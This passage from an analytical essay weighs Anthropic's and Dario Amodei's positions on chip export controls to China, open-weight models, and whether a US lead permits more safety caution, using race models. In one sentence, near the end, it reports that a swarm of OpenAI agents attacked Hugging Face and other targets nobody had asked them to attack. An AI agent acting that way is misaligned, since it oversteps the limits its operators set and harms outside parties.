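Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build better models than the US has, which a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would not prevent. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. His second fear was that criminals or terrorists would misuse powerful models.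 He thought open weights might increase this risk, but that banning legitimate American businesses from using the models would not stop criminals or terrorists.

He proposed keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access favors defenders. He wrote that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

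### Whether Amodei's positions are consistent

Amodei can consistently oppose both a ban on open weights and the sale of chips to China. Chip controls limit which models China can train and how much it can run them, while a ban would limit what Americans do with models China has already trained. A ban would not stop the secret military model he fears, because China would need chips to build it but no American users. His refusal to support a ban is some evidence against Sacks's accusation, because a ban would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors.

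Wolf doesn't discuss one drawback of his position. Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so if chip controls slow those companies down, the world gets fewer of the models he calls a public good. Amodei, by contrast, sees this partly as a benefit, because it hampers the training of models "out of reach of US law".

Safety testing is harder to reconcile with Amodei's opposition to a ban. The US cannot make a Chinese company test a model before publishing it. If a published model failed an American test, the government could do little except forbid American companies to use it, which he says would not stop criminals. He recognizes that testing would have to be global and include China. Without China's agreement, his rule would either leave out Chinese open-weight models or ban some of them.

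Amodei called American businesses' use of Chinese models "certainly irrelevant" to his main concern. That is also in some tension with the warning about cheap Chinese AI in Anthropic's *2028* paper, published ten weeks earlier. He was writing about military power and repression, while the paper also covered economic influence. Someone who takes the paper's warning seriously has a reason to want American companies to use fewer Chinese models. Chip controls will not bring that about, but competitive American open-weight models might, and both the House chairs and the signers of the letter want the US to build them.

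## Whether a US-led world is the right aim

Even if the controls work and only the US and its allies have powerful AI for a year or two, Amodei's conclusion depends on the value judgment that this world is better than one in which China has powerful AI too. Many of the reasons for and against that judgment can be checked, though counting chips cannot settle it.

### The case against a Chinese equal

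Amodei's reasons, given near the end of the essay, are that DeepSeek answers to an authoritarian government that has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad, and that this government would be "far more unfettered" if it matched the US in AI. He objects to the form of government rather than the country, and told ChinaTalk that his view would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path.

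Anthropic has since explained the danger of repression in more detail. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and punishment, which limits how much they can repress people, but AI could do much of that work. Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

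Repression in Xinjiang is good evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to do. But the government did it without powerful AI, and reading people's messages takes few chips. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 read 2,000 tokens a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people. At two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses per token, that is about 2 × 10²³ operations a day. An H100 running at 30% of its top speed does about 5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so some 4,000 of them would be enough, and China has hundreds of times that many. Constant analysis of video, or an AI agent assigned to every citizen, would take far more. Chip controls might limit those, but they can't prevent mass surveillance that needs so few chips, so fear of repression is a weaker reason for the controls than fear of military dominance.

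Anthropic also warns that Chinese technology helps autocrats in other countries. Ding replies in ChinAI that many Americans made a similar mistake when they expected the internet to spread democracy, and it failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. He quotes two scholars of internet governance who see no more reason to expect Chinese infrastructure to make other governments authoritarian. His reply is good for democracies but weaker for existing dictatorships, which could use cheaper tools to stay in power.

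### Sharing the benefits but not the chips

Amodei wants people in China to share AI's benefits in science and medicine. But sellers can't restrict a chip to those uses, because the same chip can help design a cancer drug or a weapon, and the seller loses control of it once it reaches China. He therefore proposed selling access to American models instead and refusing dangerous requests.

In the ChinaTalk interview, his examples of requests to refuse were building a hydrogen bomb, finding nuclear submarines and developing orbital weapons. Those are easy to recognize, but deciding whether to help a Chinese company write navigation software for delivery drones is much harder, since an army could use most of the same code. Selling answers to Chinese customers on a large scale would also make distillation easier, because a developer collecting training data can pose as an ordinary customer.

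Anthropic's later statements are less compatible with sharing. Its *2028* paper lists biotechnology, semiconductors and advanced materials among the fields where a lead in AI would widen America's advantage. Chhabra asked the Senate for "as large of a lead as possible" in science, technology and manufacturing as well as in AI. The US could still sell China the drugs its AI discovers, but it can't keep a growing lead in biotechnology while giving Chinese scientists equal use of the tools that produce that lead.

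### More than two worlds

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objects that Amodei leaves out a world in which people choose not to turn AI into a weapon. It also points out that American companies are militarizing AI. OpenAI, for example, had already partnered with the defense company Anduril. Ding compares Anthropic's two scenarios to the false choices that religious fanatics offer. He adds that AI systems don't divide neatly by country, since the American startup Perplexity lets subscribers use a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

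Amodei's two worlds don't cover every possibility. Nobody might build powerful AI for many years, or dozens of countries might have it, and countries could use it in different ways. But these other possibilities are a reason to oppose the controls only if one of them is better, achievable, and less likely when China has fewer chips. 404 Media's suggestion doesn't meet the last condition, because the US could restrain its own military AI and still refuse to sell China chips. Ding writes that other scenarios are likelier than Anthropic's two, but that he didn't have time to sketch them.

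A more specific alternative is to slow AI down everywhere. The idea goes back to at least 2023, but leading AI executives began to support it only in 2026. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, partly because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. The US might then have a smaller lead but more time to make AI safe. Amodei now wants democracies to slow down and seek coordination with China, which goes beyond the choice he offered in 2025, though he would keep the export controls.

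### Power in American hands

A monopoly on powerful AI could be dangerous whoever holds it. Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies to every government, including the American one. A president who no longer needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate would be free of the restraint they impose. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei himself treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI tyranny.

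The US has elections, independent courts and several competing AI companies. These are good reasons to trust it more than China with such a monopoly, but they don't show that anyone should have one. When the Commerce Department temporarily cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, citing what Goldstein calls "undefined national security concerns", citizens of allied countries also lost access. In a world led by "the US and its allies", the allies might therefore have powerful AI only when the US government allows it.

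Letting China have powerful AI would not protect Americans from abuses by their own government. It could help other countries more, by giving them a second supplier of AI and making it harder for the US to coerce them. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes an international body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That would directly address US allies' vulnerability to coercion, but the US and China would both have to accept the body's authority.

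### How other countries would respond

Critics who draw on international relations theory think an open bid for dominance would be self-defeating, because China would race harder and other countries would look for ways to depend less on the US. Even a dominant US might not get its way. In 1998, when it had no serious rival, it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

People who favor racing often assume it is each side's best choice whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes disaster more likely and gives rivals more reason to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the US and China to cooperate on safety research.

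A model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) helps to show when each side is right. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* is the value of coming first. Racing reduces safety from 1 to 0.85. In a simplified version, the two sides are evenly matched, a side that races always beats one that pauses, and only the winner's safety matters:

| One side's choice | Its payoff if the other pauses | Its payoff if the other races |
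|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 − *W*/2 | 0.85 × (1 − *W*) |
| Race | 0.85 | 0.85 × (1 − *W*/2) |

If *W* is above 0.3, racing is the better choice in both columns, so the two sides race whatever they say in public. If *W* is below 0.3, each side does best by copying the other. Each would then race only if it expected its rival to, so an American leader who publicly called for dominance could start a race that neither country wanted. Amodei thinks the winner could lead the world in everything, which implies a large *W*, so on his view calls for dominance do little harm. Someone who expects AI to change the balance of power slowly has much more reason to worry about them.

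Amodei told ChinaTalk that the plan was to negotiate from a position of strength, not to "crush our adversaries", which he doubted would work. This aim is more moderate than the essay's "commanding and long-lasting lead". It also limits how long the US could insist on staying ahead, since, as Salib (2026) points out in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, China would not accept a deal that left it permanently in second place.

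### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese rivals, and it now has more at stake than in January 2025. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race, preparing to go public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Ding worries about public debate, writing in ChinAI that many of the people best able to criticize Anthropic's views on China now work for the company or hope to, including several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy.

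Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The company has also promised, without waiting for its competitors, to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. His call for slower progress is weaker evidence of sacrifice. He wrote that if companies slowed down together, they would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a joint slowdown could benefit a company in the lead.

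Real sacrifices would show that Amodei is sincere, but not that he is right. His motives matter most for claims that readers can't check, such as what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train or how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. They matter much less when outsiders have checked the facts, as Epoch AI has done for chip supplies. Outsiders can also check most of the case for preferring a US-led world, because the records of the US and Chinese governments are public.

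### Whether a large lead allows more caution

Amodei also has a reason for wanting the US to lead that would apply whatever the character of the Chinese government. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would overtake the US if American safety laws slowed the US down. A country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time for safety, or by holding its rival back. He favors export controls because they hold China back.

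*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's care is the probability that its AI is safe. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

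Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If both take care *s*, the second team can catch up by reducing its care by Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*

This is how careful the leader can be before the second team gains by cutting corners to overtake it:

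| Leader's advantage Δ | Leader's care if *e* is 0.5 | Leader's care if *e* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

The model partly supports Amodei, since doubling the lead doubles the leader's care until care reaches 100%. But enmity reduces care, so if chip controls raised both the American lead and the enmity between the two countries by 50%, the leader would be no more careful than before.

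Armstrong and colleagues also found less danger when capability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1, doubling the range of possible capabilities from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. More surprisingly, they found that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. If neither team knew even its own capability, those chances would fall to 50% and zero. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities have the opposite effect because they make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace.

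Ding cites Armstrong and colleagues as a reason to doubt that a large US lead is safer, but the passage he quotes is about the number of teams. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that has no need to cut corners on safety. This doesn't contradict the finding that a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

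A better objection is that an American company's closest rival is usually another American company, so keeping chips from China doesn't widen OpenAI's lead over Anthropic or Google. Chinese models were months behind in 2026, yet a swarm of OpenAI's agents still attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei himself warns of a commercial "race to the bottom". He argues in the ChinaTalk interview that one law can bind all the American companies, but no authority can bind both the US and China. In November 2026 he proposed such a law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, but Congress has not passed one.

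The model also ignores how careful the follower is, because it assumes that only the winner builds an AI. In reality, a Chinese AI could cause a disaster even if China were behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A simple game is weak evidence about governments and companies, but Chinese developers already take fewer precautions than American ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. If falling further behind made them more reckless, a wider gap would make Chinese AI more dangerous even as it made American AI safer.

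Another question is how much of its lead the US can give up. Amodei imagined using six months of a two-year lead, but the actual lead was only about four to six months in the summer of 2026. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would help China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the lead in computing power matters more, and he puts that lead at nine to one. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could then match the Chinese company's pace with less than a third of its compute and use much of the rest for safety.

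Parrack's argument is the best support for the caution claim, because a company with more chips can slow down and still speed up again if China gets too close. But the argument depends on keeping American models and methods secret. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy them overnight, and he wants companies to use part of the slowdown to improve their security.
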